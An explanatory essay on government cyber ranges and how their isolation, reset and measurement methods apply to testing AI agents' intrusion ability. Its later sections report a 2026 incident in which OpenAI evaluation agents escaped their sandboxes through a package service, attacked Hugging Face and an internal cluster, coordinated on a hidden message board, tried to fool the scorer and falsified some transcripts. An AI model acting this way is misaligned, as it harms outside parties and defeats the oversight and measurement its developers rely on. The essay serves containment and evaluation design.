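# Military and National Cyber Ranges as Precedents and Infrastructure for AI Intrusion Testing

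## What is a cyber range, and what did governments build them for?

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines on which people can launch attacks and practise defences without affecting systems in real use. The name comes from the shooting range. Armed forces and government laboratories, above all in the United States, have built such networks since the late 1990s to test security products, train staff and hold exercises. Their experience is relevant to the newer problem of measuring whether an artificial intelligence system can break into a computer network, because those tests also need a target that can safely be damaged.

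A small range might hold twelve virtual machines (software copies of computers, several of which share one physical machine) arranged as an office: eight staff workstations, a mail server, a file server, a web server and a domain controller, which checks everyone's passwords. The attacker uses a thirteenth machine, on a separate network segment that stands in for the internet. Sensors copy the traffic between machines and collect their logs. The organisers use a control network to start the machines, read the sensors and restore everything from saved images after the attack. The attacker has no route to the control network, because an intruder who reached it could delete the record of the intrusion or corrupt the images used to start the next attempt. *A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds* (Davis and Magrath, 2013), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes a commercial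 training platform that is likewise divided into target, attack and control networks.

An event is one scheduled use of a range. In an event on the toy office, the attacker might send a malicious e-mail, gain control of one workstation, find an administrator's password in its memory and use that password to open the file server. Afterwards, the organisers study the logs, wipe the machines and reload the clean images.

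### Emulation and simulation

The toy office is an emulation because it runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines joined by virtual links. A simulation would model the machines' behaviour mathematically without running their software. Hwang and Bush (2015) borrow terms from biology in *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report for the US Defense Department. They call work on the real system *in situ*, computer simulation *in silico*, and work on a range *in vitro*. A range is less faithful than the real system but easier to control and repeat.

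Simulation is cheap and scales well. Davis and Magrath describe a single commercial appliance that could simulate hundreds of thousands of hosts. Its weakness is that the designer decides in advance which attacks work. F. Cohen's 1999 simulator, for example, determined the outcome of attacks from a classification of threats, attack types and protective measures, and Davis and Magrath object that this classification lacked validation. Such a model can still teach a commander what it is like to lose a radar site, but it is a poor test of an intruder's skill because the intruder cannot discover a flaw that nobody put into the model.

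Emulation avoids this but needs more hardware. Davis and Magrath suggest about ten virtual machines per physical host as a reasonable balance, because with more, the machines compete for the host's resources and behave less like separate computers. Running real software also doesn't guarantee accurate results. Davis and Magrath report a comparison in which researchers ran the same denial-of-service attack (one that overloads a system until it stops responding) on a simulated network and on two emulation testbeds, Emulab and DETER. All three gave different results. Davis and Magrath conclude that the exact numbers from an emulated range may not carry over to a real network, though the qualitative findings should.

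Many ranges mix the two methods. LARIAT, a Lincoln Laboratory testbed, ran real applications and real attacks but simulated the office workers, using statistical models that moved each virtual user from one task to the next. Without user activity, an attack is far easier to spot than it would be on a network in normal use.

### Testing, training and exercises

Governments use ranges to test products and weapons, train people, and hold exercises. In testing, engineers put a firewall, a command system or an attack tool on the range and measure how it performs before anyone relies on it. In training, people can make mistakes without doing harm. In exercises, whole teams work against each other for hours or days. Sources classify these uses differently. Davis and Magrath count exercises as training and list research as a separate role, while the "cyber range" glossary entry from NIST, the US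 standards institute, covers training and exercises but not product testing. Training was the most common use among the roughly thirty ranges and testbeds in the Australian survey.

A range that suits one use may suit another badly. Even within training, Hwang and Bush consider that commanders and network defenders need fundamentally different range capabilities, because commanders need to see the effect of an attack on their operation, while defenders need "the trail of bits". Testing has a different requirement, which is that the range can reproduce the same conditions from one run to the next.

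Cyber exercises divide participants into teams named by colour. The red team attacks, the blue team defends, and the white team writes the scenario, sets the scoring and referees. The Royal Military College of Canada ran a small exercise in its computer security laboratory, where about ten trainees defended some twenty virtual systems on seven physical hosts. About five people attacked and three controlled the event. Maintaining the hosts alone required one full-time employee. In 2001 the US National Security Agency launched a larger contest for military academies, the Cyber Defence Exercise. Its blue teams received misconfigured machines, repaired what they could, and then had to keep mail, web and chat services running for the rest of the four days while the red team attacked.

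### Why live networks would not do

A working network is more realistic than any range, and somebody has already paid for it. Four things rule it out for most purposes.

Practicing attacks on a live network is risky because an attack that gets out of hand can stop a hospital or a power station, and some military equipment has no replacement. *Emulytics at Sandia National Laboratories*, a paper on emulation at one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, reports that analysts and trainers who use operational systems keep to the most benign activities for this reason. Practicing on a live network can also be illegal. Breaking into a computer without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries, and an attack can easily spread to machines that belong to somebody else. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide, recommends ranges as a "safe, legal environment" for practice.

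Secrecy matters more to armed forces than to companies. An attack tool used on an open network leaves traces, and anyone who collects them can study the tool and prepare for it. Davis and Magrath thought defence organisations might need their own trusted ranges to keep their techniques private, even where researchers could share cheaper facilities.

The last problem is that tests on a working network are hard to repeat, because nobody fully controls it. Staff log on and off, patches arrive, and traffic rises and falls, so a second attack runs against a different network from the first. The tester cannot tell whether a new result comes from a change in the tool or in the network. Hwang and Bush add that real systems can be too complex to monitor properly with sensors, or can produce more data than anyone can use.

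Foreign adversaries did not face these constraints, according to early briefings on the US National Cyber Range described by Davis and Magrath. The complaint was that adversaries tested their tools directly on real American networks, with real users, while US operators had only small standalone ranges.

### From testbeds to national ranges

The first American cyber ranges were research testbeds and military training ranges. LARIAT dates from 1997. The University of Utah built Emulab, which researchers anywhere could use free of charge, and in 2004 the DETER project began adapting Emulab's software for security experiments because new defensive tools kept failing when they moved from small tests to real deployments. The US Air Force trained its staff on a system named SIMTEX, including in a 2002 exercise called Black Demon. The military's Information Operations Range opened in 2006 and was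 running more than 100 experiments a year by 2010, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA builds Cyber Range to test security measures*. Many of these facilities were not connected to one another, and building a test network took weeks or months, according to Michael VanPutte in AFCEA's *Defense Researchers Developing National Cyber Test Range*. VanPutte managed the National Cyber Range programme at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The programme came out of a national cybersecurity initiative that the Bush administration signed in 2008. VanPutte wanted automation above all, and told Route Fifty that he did not want to spend six months on a test and another three on the analysis. DARPA built prototypes with contractors, and the Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center has run the range since October 2012.

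The best-known line of development in Europe began with exercises. Estonia and Sweden held a bilateral exercise in 2008, according to Ottis's *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (2024). In May 2010 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn and the Swedish National Defence College followed it with Baltic Cyber Shield. Geers's *Live Fire Exercise* describes how six blue teams from northern European governments, armed forces and universities spent two days defending the networks of fictional power companies against a red team of twenty. This event grew into Locked Shields, now a yearly exercise with thousands of participants. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) dates the series from 2010, although Ottis, who has served on the white team throughout the series, notes that the name came into use only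 in 2012.

### What an AI intrusion test needs from a range

In an AI intrusion test, the attacker is an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a human directing each one. On the toy office, its tools might be a command line on the attacker's machine, a scanner that lists which services respond, and a file for notes. The testers choose a foothold, such as one junior employee's password, and a goal that is clearly either met or not, such as reading a marked file on the file server. They also set a budget, which caps the number of steps, the hours or the amount of text that the model may process. A run is one attempt, from a clean start until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up the budget. The main result of the test is the number of successful runs, say four out of twenty. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government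 body, builds ranges for such tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Most range events test a product under attack or the people who defend it, with the attacker as part of the equipment. AI intrusion testing instead uses the network to test the attacker. The closest military precedent is the trial of an attack tool, but a conventional tool does much the same thing each time, whereas an AI agent may take a different route from the same starting point.

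A range must meet five requirements for such a test. Hwang and Bush wrote their design principles for defence tests, well before agents of this kind existed, but several of the principles also apply here.

- Realism: the agent has to meet real software with real flaws, and also the users, traffic and defences of a working network. Davis and Magrath doubted results from older standalone networks because these were small and oversimplified. The same doubt applies to an agent that succeeds in an empty office of twelve machines.

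- Containment: neither the attack code nor the agent's own actions may reach outside systems. Complete isolation is expensive to keep up. DETER began with a strict separation from the internet and later allowed controlled access, because some experiments depended on online services that would have taken a huge effort to rebuild inside. An agent adds a complication when its model runs on the developer's servers, since a channel must then stay open across the boundary for the whole run.

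- Fast reset: every run has to begin on an untouched network. SIMTEX could return to its starting state in under ten minutes, which is ample for a human exercise. At ten minutes a time, 200 consecutive runs on one copy of a network would use up 33 hours in resets alone. Parallel copies save the time but need more hardware.

- Measurement: testers need to know how far each run got and by which steps, including the runs that failed. Hwang and Bush warn that instruments lose accuracy as a red team advances, since the attackers are disabling or taking over the machines that the instruments observe. Records that matter therefore belong on the control network. They also recommend a time-stamped log of the event coordinator's decisions, without which analysts cannot separate valid data from invalid.

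- Many repetitions: four successes in twenty runs fit a true success rate anywhere between about 6 and 44 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). Forty in 200 narrow this to roughly 15 to 26 per cent. Nobody can set up 200 runs by hand at a reasonable cost, so the range needs what Hwang and Bush call "end-to-end automation", where an operator enters the parameters, presses start and collects the data at the end. The Information Operations Range's 100 or so experiments a year were a busy schedule for human teams. A single question about a single agent can take more runs than that, although one experiment may of course contain several trials.

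## How is a test built and run on the US National Cyber Range?

DARPA designed the National Cyber Range (NCR) to remove most of the manual work from cyber testing. According to VanPutte's 2009 slides, *The Future of Cyber Experimentation and Testing*, staff at the time configured machines by hand or with scripts, managers set schedules months ahead, and customers had to bring everything they needed to the range. Some customers altered the system they had come to test because the testbed could not accommodate it as it was.

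Tamburello (2016), then deputy director of the range, names four "DARPA Hard Problems" behind it in *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range*: rapid emulation, automation, separation of security levels, and sanitisation. The range should copy a large network quickly, with software configuring it to save time. Older ranges ran a single test at a single level of classification, but the NCR's Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS) architecture lets tests at different levels share equipment. Sanitisation returns that equipment to a known clean state after an event. Aviation Week's *Whatever Happened to Darpa's Cyber Range?* describes a military range in Texas where contamination ruined an expensive test of a virus more than once because someone had forgotten to clean the equipment.

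VanPutte also wanted to speed up or slow down time inside a test, and to turn any physical machine into an exact virtual copy within four hours of receiving it. He called the copying "a really hard technological challenge" in a 2010 interview for *DARPA Builds Cyber Range To Test Security Measures*. The range's managers advertised neither ability in their briefings from 2015 to 2017.

### From prototype to service

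DARPA asked for proposals for the National Cyber Range in May 2008, and seven contractors worked on initial designs in 2009. According to the Information Sciences Institute (ISI), one of them, Sparta, received $8.6 million and brought in ISI's DETER team and the University of Utah, where Emulab began. DARPA chose Lockheed Martin and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory for the next phase instead, awarding them $31 million in February 2010 to build and evaluate prototypes. The range that went into service is at Lockheed Martin's site in Orlando, Florida.

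DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) shows funding falling from $49.8 million in fiscal 2010 to a planned $10 million a year afterward. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) shows that the prototype was complete and that Congress had halved the 2012 budget because of delays. VanPutte's timeline had allowed up to two years after the prototype to build a full range, but the budget papers mention a business model for operating the prototype, which suggests that the prototype itself became the working range.

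The range ran seven large experiments for several defence organisations during a one-year beta phase that ended in November 2012, according to DARPA's *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012). That is far fewer than the roughly 100 a year at the older Information Operations Range, but DARPA counted only large experiments, and the system was still under trial.

DARPA develops technology and does not run facilities, so the range needed a new owner. In 2010 VanPutte thought the new owner might be an agency outside the Defense Department. By February 2012 the plan was to hand the range to US Cyber Command, the military's operational command for cyberspace. In October 2012 the range instead went to the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the department's test ranges. The center offered the range as a service to any defence programme that needed a test.

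### Scoping and the test specification

Suppose a military programme office wants to know whether a new intrusion detector would protect its command system. The office contacts the Test Resource Management Center, which assigns a test director. According to a process chart that the National Cyber Range (2017) presented at a conference, the two sides then hold a series of technical meetings to define the technical scope, plan resources and identify anything that engineers must develop specially. The event also gets a place on the range's master schedule.

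Christensen (2015), then the range's director, explains in *The National Cyber Range* that customers can choose how much of the work range staff do. At one extreme, range staff deliver a working network and clean it up afterwards, while the customer does everything else. At the other, range staff plan and run the whole test, and the customer reviews their work from time to time. The department funds the range centrally, so customers pay only for such things as their own staff, travel, special equipment and the system under test. Events are formally added to the schedule or moved at a monthly review, so even a simple request has to wait for one.

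The meetings produce a written specification. The Cyber Range Interoperability Standards Working Group's *CRIS Cyber Range Lexicon*, a draft vocabulary sponsored by the range's owner, lists what such a plan contains: the schedule, network, scenario, measures of success, instruments and duties of each participating range. Separate plans cover the background traffic and the data to collect. For the intrusion detector, the specification would state which version of the command system to copy, which attacks to launch, how many ordinary users to imitate and what counts as a detection.

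On the NCR, staff enter these decisions into a test specification tool, and later tools build from them. Having all the tools use the same description prevents mismatches. *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* (Braje, 2016), an account of work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, explains that ranges typically kept separate descriptions for building the network and generating its traffic. The two did not match, and staff lost time reconciling them. Lincoln's shared format also lets software check the description for errors before the event uses any range time, which is scarce and expensive.

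### Build and verification

Christensen's briefing describes how the NCR builds a network from a specification. An allocation tool selects the hardware and software an event needs from the range's common pool, and a provisioning tool connects the hardware in the right layout. Configuration software then sets up the programs on each machine.

Braje describes ALIVE, Lincoln's equivalent tool, in more detail. It creates the user machines, routers, firewalls and many of the servers, installs their operating systems, and adds browsers, office programs and mail clients. It also creates user accounts in bulk, with passwords and mailboxes. Braje notes that commercial tools could already make identical copies of one network, but a range needs a different network for almost every event.

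Customers can attach their own hardware and software, either on site or over secure military networks. In principle the range can treat this equipment as a black box, with engineers connecting to its normal network ports and leaving the inside alone. The approvals then concern the connection. Under the working group's scheme, the officials responsible for security at each range and for the whole event use an interconnection agreement to record the equipment, its protection level and the procedures. This should spare the customer a new accreditation of the whole facility, which is already approved for work up to Top Secret. Full reassessment is slow; in 2016 the NCR paused operations from about mid-August to the end of October for a periodic security review and an equipment upgrade, and it did not receive its new authorisation until February 2017.

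Christensen claims that automation cuts timelines from "weeks or months to hours or days", and the National Cyber Range repeated the claim in 2017. This is the range's own estimate. Neither briefing gives a before-and-after time for any particular event or makes clear whether the estimate includes the scoping meetings. The claim is plausible for the build itself, where software replaces manual installation and wiring.

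Automation helps much less with getting organisations to cooperate. *Cyber Range Infrastructure Limitations and Needs of Tomorrow* (Urias, Stout and colleagues, 2018) collects problems from several years of range events for Sandia National Laboratories. Organisations that supplied part of a network often failed to pass on its passwords. Field engineers typed configurations line by line because nobody had prepared them in advance. In one event, people changed the network without logging the changes, so staff had to reload the machine images several times. In another, missing firmware delayed deployment by several hours. The paper does not name the ranges in these examples, so the problems are not a measure of the NCR's own performance, but they are ones that a specification tool cannot fix.

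Before the event starts, the staff verify the network. The working group distinguishes between checking that each component meets its own specification and checking that the whole environment meets the customer's requirements. Both checks are necessary because sound components can still form a broken network. Urias and colleagues describe a deployment in which many virtual devices could not reach one another. The devices worked once the staff moved them onto a single physical computer, and the fault turned out to be in the range's own network switches. In the intrusion detector test, a similar fault could block the attacks and make the detector look better than it is.

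### Attack, measurement and clean-up

The event can begin once the checks pass. The red and blue teams work on the event network, which contains the emulated machines and the system under test. The white team normally works from a separate control network. Under the event rules, attackers may not attack the range's support tools, but they may attack any scanner or sensor that belongs to the emulated network.

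The detector also needs ordinary traffic to search through. The virtual users in Lincoln's LARIAT testbed write documents, send mail and sometimes click on malicious links, which gives an attacker a way in. A closed range has no internet for them to browse, so Lincoln copies pages from tens of thousands of websites and hosts them inside. Braje also describes a framework that launches automated attacks, many of them from Metasploit, a widely used kit for testing network security. In a test like this one, the framework gives the detector a steady baseline of attacks to catch, and a human red team can hide its own work among them.

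Meanwhile, sensors collect packets, logs and the state of each machine, following the data collection plan. The working group recommends putting the sensors on a separate network, at least conceptually, so that measuring the event doesn't disturb it. VanPutte also wanted synchronised clocks on every device. If two machines' clocks differ by several seconds, an intruder can appear in the logs to open a file before stealing the password for it.

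After the event, analysts compare the data with the measures in the specification. The customer may receive a short first assessment and later a final report, which also documents any failures in data collection. A separate document records what the organisers would do differently. The staff store or purge the data, and a sanitisation tool cleans the hardware and returns it to the pool for the next customer.

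### What 40,000 nodes means

Christensen put the range's maximum size at 40,000 "high-fidelity virtual nodes" but does not name an event that reached it. A node is a point on the network, such as a workstation, server or router, and "high-fidelity" implies that each one runs real software. Tamburello cites thousands of nodes in the major training exercises that the range supported remotely. By 2017 the range's own briefing claimed only "thousands" of virtual nodes and did not explain the change.

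At the ten virtual machines per host that Davis and Magrath recommended, 40,000 nodes would need 4,000 physical hosts. A range with fewer hosts has to run more virtual machines on each or use lighter nodes, and either choice makes the copy of the network less faithful. Simulating realistic users adds to the load, because each of Lincoln's traffic generators needs a complete operating system. The node count also doesn't measure how varied the network is. An intruder would find far fewer distinct weaknesses in 40,000 copies of one workstation than in a few hundred different machines. Ferguson, Tall and Olsen (2014) stress diversity alongside scale in *National Cyber Range Overview*, and describe a mixture of virtual machines, physical hardware and emulated traffic.

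AI testers might make better use of the 40,000-node capacity by dividing it into many small networks. It would hold about 3,000 separate copies of a thirteen-machine office (twelve targets and the attacker's computer), enough to run hundreds of attempts at the same time.

### An AI agent test through the same steps

Suppose a laboratory wants to test an AI agent on that toy office in 200 runs. The agent starts each run with a junior employee's password, and its goal is a marked file on the file server.

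The specification already covers the network, scenario, measures and data, so the laboratory would only need to add the agent's tools, its budget and the number of runs. The automated build suits AI testing because it makes every copy of the office from the same description. Verification should also include a scripted attack that follows a known route to the marked file before the agent starts, to confirm that the route is open. Otherwise, the testers might blame the agent for a failure caused by a broken switch.

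Scoping suits AI testing less well. Meetings and a monthly schedule review are reasonable for a weapon system that takes years to develop, but an AI laboratory may want to repeat the same test on a new model within days. The range could reduce the delay by approving the office once and keeping its specification for later models. Tamburello counts reusable content among the range's efficiencies. The laboratory would still need a place on the schedule each time.

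Repeating a test many times is harder. In 2015 the NCR could run up to four events at once, and each followed a loop that began with the pool of equipment and ended with sanitisation. If every run went through the whole loop and took a day, 200 runs would take 200 days one at a time, or 50 days four at a time. The laboratory would have to fit the runs inside a single event. The range's terminology allows for this, since an event can have several execution phases, in series or in parallel, and a checkpoint saves the state of the network so that staff can return to it. VanPutte listed rapid reset among his requirements, and Christensen gives the evaluation of "hundreds of scenarios" as a reason to use a range.

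Even so, neither the 2015 nor the 2017 process chart includes an automatic loop between runs. The laboratory would need a program on the control network that restores the checkpoint, repeats the verification, starts the agent, stops it when the budget runs out and files the records before starting again. The range appears to have most of the parts, but somebody would have to join them and show that run 200 begins from the same state as run 1.

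The range's instruments are well suited to testing an AI agent. Packet captures and machine logs would show how far the agent got in each run, including failed ones. The laboratory would add a transcript of the model's output and every command it issued, timestamped by the same clock as the sensors. A separate control network, which is usual in human exercises, becomes essential because testers shouldn't rely on an agent to leave the support tools alone, as a human red team can agree to do.

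Giving the agent access to its model is the most awkward part. The NCR's main facility is a closed building accredited for secret intelligence, and in 2015 its remote connections ran over restricted military test networks. These restrictions make it hard to provide the open connection an agent needs when its model runs on the developer's servers. The developer could bring in a server holding the model and attach it as a black box, as other customers do with their equipment. The developer would then have to trust the facility with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, and the facility would need enough specialised processors to run it. Neither Christensen nor the 2017 briefing lists such processors among the range's assets.

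The alternative is to connect the range to the developer, which would put an outside link into a facility built to avoid such links. Christensen mentions an unclassified support centre, which looks like the easier place to try this because the toy office contains nothing secret. He does not indicate in his briefing whether the centre can reach the internet.

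## How do ranges contain live malicious code, and would that hold AI agents?

Government ranges exist partly so that people can release code that would be dangerous anywhere else. Christensen gives the example of worms, which are malware that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone directing it. On the NCR, a customer can release a worm on a copy of a military network and watch how far it spreads. *National Cyber Range*, the Test Resource Management Center's official description of the facility, says the operators offer customers "the unconstrained use of malware". They can do so because several barriers surround each test, each blocking a different escape route.

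### The layers of containment

The outermost barrier is physical. An air gap means that no cable or radio link joins a network to the internet, so code inside cannot spread there directly. The NCR's secure building is still connected to the restricted military networks that remote customers use, and a dedicated MILS network now links several range facilities, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex*. A worm that escaped its test might therefore threaten another military site before it threatened the public.

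Many attacks need something that looks like the internet. Malware often contacts an outside server for instructions, and a malicious e-mail needs a source. The NCR therefore creates its own web servers, mail servers and users to imitate the public internet. Christensen lists movement across the internet among the tactics that people should practise only in isolation, and the imitation lets them practise it without sending traffic outside the range.

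Inside the building, the control network is separate from the test network, and MILS partitions separate up to four simultaneous tests. According to Christensen, one reason to run tests at different classification levels is that attack tools are often classified higher than the exercises that use them. The partitions hide secret tools from other tests and also stop malicious code from spreading between tests.

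Wireless equipment needs its own barrier because unplugging cables doesn't stop radio signals. The NCR has a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks them, where customers can attack phones and tablets. Without it, an infected phone might connect to a device outside the room.

### How commands cross into a sealed test

A range has to keep exchanging commands with untrusted tests. *A Secure Architecture for the Range-Level Command and Control System* (Rosenstein and Corvese, 2012) describes how the Johns Hopkins prototype did this. Its command and control system managed the range's equipment, ran many tests at once and enforced the isolation of each. The prototype was part of the same programme as the NCR, but the range that went into service is the one at Lockheed Martin's site, so the NCR may use a different design.

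Each test ran in a "container", which here means a group of physical machines assigned to that test. A switch connected the machines at the cabling level. Each container had its own experiment controller, and the range discarded both when the test ended. Rosenstein and Corvese assumed that an attacker already controlled every container and might send malicious commands to the rest of the range.

If a workstation in the toy office fails, the experiment controller requests a replacement. The request first reaches a cross-domain guard, a filter between networks at different security levels that lets through only a few specific kinds of request. Each container has its own guard. The Range Controller then applies the range's operating rules. If the request requires a change to the equipment, the Range Controller passes it to the Transaction System, which fills in a fixed template for that task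 and produces an ordered list of small steps, including isolation checks. The Action Processor verifies the steps and carries them out one at a time. Only the Action Processor can change the cabling or the power.

No component can request, plan and execute a change alone. An attacker who controls a container can choose from a short list of tasks but cannot write a new command, and the Transaction System rejects a permitted task if its details would break the isolation. The attacker can still flood the system with valid requests. Rosenstein and Corvese addressed this by serving containers that send fewer requests first and refusing requests beyond a certain number.

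Insiders were a harder problem. Staff with enough access could have caused a data leak. Checks across containers would have detected the leak, but staff who could alter the checking systems could also alter the logs.

### Sanitisation and its limits

Attack code and classified data can remain on disks, in memory, in router and switch settings, and in saved machine images. The next customer may not have clearance to see the classified data. Wiping the disks, reloading clean images and cutting the power remove most of the leftover code and data.

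Christensen claims that the NCR can restore equipment even after exposure to sophisticated code that nobody has analysed. This is a demanding standard, because staff who don't know what the code does can't just check the places where it hides and have to restore everything. The official description goes further and claims that sanitisation leaves "no trace" of the test network or its data. Both claims come from the operators, and neither source gives a method or an independent check.

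The most difficult part is firmware, the software stored on chips inside network cards, disk drives and motherboards, which runs beneath the operating system. Wiping a disk doesn't change it, and compromised firmware may return a clean copy of itself when a scanner tries to read it. To restore it with confidence, staff need a trusted version for each device model and sometimes direct access to the chip. Virtual machines offer some protection that physical equipment doesn't, because code inside them can normally access only virtual hardware.

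Rosenstein and Corvese proposed buying only from trusted vendors and testing new hardware and firmware before use, which guards against equipment that arrives faulty or malicious. They gave no procedure for a device attacked during a test. A cautious operator might scrap such a device or keep it for hostile tests only. Customers' own equipment is another gap, because the NCR promises in its official description to sanitise only the equipment it provides.

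### An attacker that can study the range

A worm follows its code, so one written to exploit a single flaw in a file-sharing program tries that flaw on every machine it reaches and fails wherever the flaw is absent. It escapes the range only if the range's own equipment has the same flaw or somebody has left a path open. An AI agent can read an error message, work out what caused it and try something else. It can also examine the systems that support the test as readily as it examines the target. Human attackers can do this too, but a red team is small and agrees to rules beforehand.

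The most fully documented case of agents leaving a test comes from OpenAI. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had been involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

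According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the missing separation was between the agents' sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and the internet. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and got out through it. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, running code on 41 of its servers and downloading four private code repositories. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

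The shared service also undermined the separation between agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. Their figures are approximate because they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so the evidence for those comes from OpenAI alone.

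Accounts of the motive differ slightly. OpenAI emphasises agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In both accounts, tasks that may have had no solution played a large part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Unlike a worm, an agent may look for another way to pass when its target turns out to be invulnerable. Using a scripted attack to confirm that a task is solvable therefore removes one reason for an agent to leave the test, as well as protecting the measurement.

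### What an air gap would have changed

An air gap would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Even with full control of the package service, the agents would have had no route to the internet, where they also found the login credentials they used in the attack. An air gap also protects against many configuration mistakes, because a wrong firewall rule opens a route to the outside only where a physical connection exists.

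It would have done much less to keep the agents apart. MILS partitions separate one event from another, and a laboratory using the NCR would probably have to fit all 200 of its runs into one event. Those runs would share a partition, separated only by virtual networks. If they also shared a package server, agents could leave messages on it, much as they did at OpenAI. The Johns Hopkins design could prevent this by giving every run its own container and guard, but each run would then need its own physical machines.

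Cleaning between runs would also have to cover any shared service. OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, which erased the first message board. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents had a new board and access to the internet the next day. In a later run, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Sanitising the machines also does not change the model. OpenAI believes training had already reinforced the habit of communicating through improvised channels, which probably made the message board a more obvious idea during the test.

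The older range design seems to control network boundaries better than OpenAI's earlier setup did. At OpenAI, agents with stolen administrator rights were able to create new points of contact between internal systems and the internet. In the Johns Hopkins design, an attacker inside a test could not reconfigure the network, because the only component that could do so sat behind the guard and accepted only fixed tasks. OpenAI now applies a similar principle by putting one layer of network controls around each high-risk sandbox and an independent layer around the cluster, so that a single failure should not open a way out.

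Staff can fail to respond to alarms even on an air-gapped range. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. An internal team had noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI halted the tests after an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had reached the internet and three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. On an air-gapped range, the same delay could have ruined the results and damaged the range, but outsiders would have been safe.

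Agents may also tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records. Analysts could check for tampering by comparing the transcript with network traffic recorded by a range's separate sensors, because the agent couldn't edit that recording. Isolating the range from the internet wouldn't provide this check.

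### A link to the model, or the model inside

Unlike a worm, which carries everything it needs, an agent has to query its model at every step. As in the toy office test on the NCR, a closed range that runs an agent must therefore either open a link to the developer's servers or bring in the model's weights.

With a filtered link, the agent's tools and the program that runs them would stay on the range. A relay would send the text of each request to the developer's model server, return the reply, and block all other destinations. This resembles the Johns Hopkins guard, but the traffic is harder to filter. The guard could be strict because it accepted only a few fixed requests. An agent's traffic consists of program output, code and ordinary language, so a filter can check its size, format and destination but cannot reliably detect hidden data. If each of 200 runs took 500 steps and sent out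 1,000 new words per step, the total would be 100 million words, too many for anyone to review before release.

The link is better suited to unclassified networks, because on a classified network the output of an ordinary command might be secret, and the developer would receive it. The relay is also software that the agent can attack, as the package service was. It should do nothing except pass messages to the model, keep no files that another run can read, and sit behind a second filter that doesn't depend on the first. The developer would also have to disable any web browsing or other tools on its side, or the agent could reach the internet through the model server. Even with these precautions, the range would no longer be air-gapped.

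Bringing the weights into the facility avoids the link but is expensive. The facility has to provide the processors, and its staff have to carry in and check every new version. Persuading the developer to trust the facility with the weights may be harder. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the models involved into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations, which suggests it would want close control over them elsewhere. The model server would need its own partition, since an agent that reached it might copy the weights or interfere with the model.

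Monitoring would add to the cost of a closed facility, because the monitor is another AI system to install and run. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitor while studying the incident.

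Cleaning up after the test is easier in one respect, because running a model doesn't change its weights, so staff can wipe the server and load a fresh copy. But the server will have processed text from the test, and a classified facility might not let it leave afterwards, so the developer could lose the hardware.

Models with published weights are the easiest to start with, because nobody has to protect them from theft. They are also worth testing, since OpenAI predicts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be comparable in ability to its own.

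### The cost of isolation

Closed ranges can be less realistic and slower to use. Ferguson and colleagues call realism in an isolated environment "a special challenge". Urias and colleagues describe a range with no internet connection where staff had a device whose licence they could activate only online. In another case, staff lost many hours trying to carry a file onto a closed network by disc because the DVD burners and readers kept failing. AI tests would require much larger transfers. OpenAI connected its sandboxes to a package service because some tasks needed extra software.

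Isolating agents without the resources they need may encourage them to look for a way out. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more during training when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. A closed range therefore needs to include the packages and reference material its tasks require.

Too much or too little isolation can distort the results. A real intruder can look up flaws and download tools, so an agent that can't do so may appear less capable than it is. But an agent with open access may find the answers. At OpenAI, some agents read the published code for ExploitGym, from which they could calculate the correct flags without exploiting anything. A local library of such material that excludes the test's own files would give agents most of what a real intruder uses without giving them the answers.

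Weak isolation also causes delays. OpenAI reports that its new safeguards came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because the company was also preparing for a more capable model.

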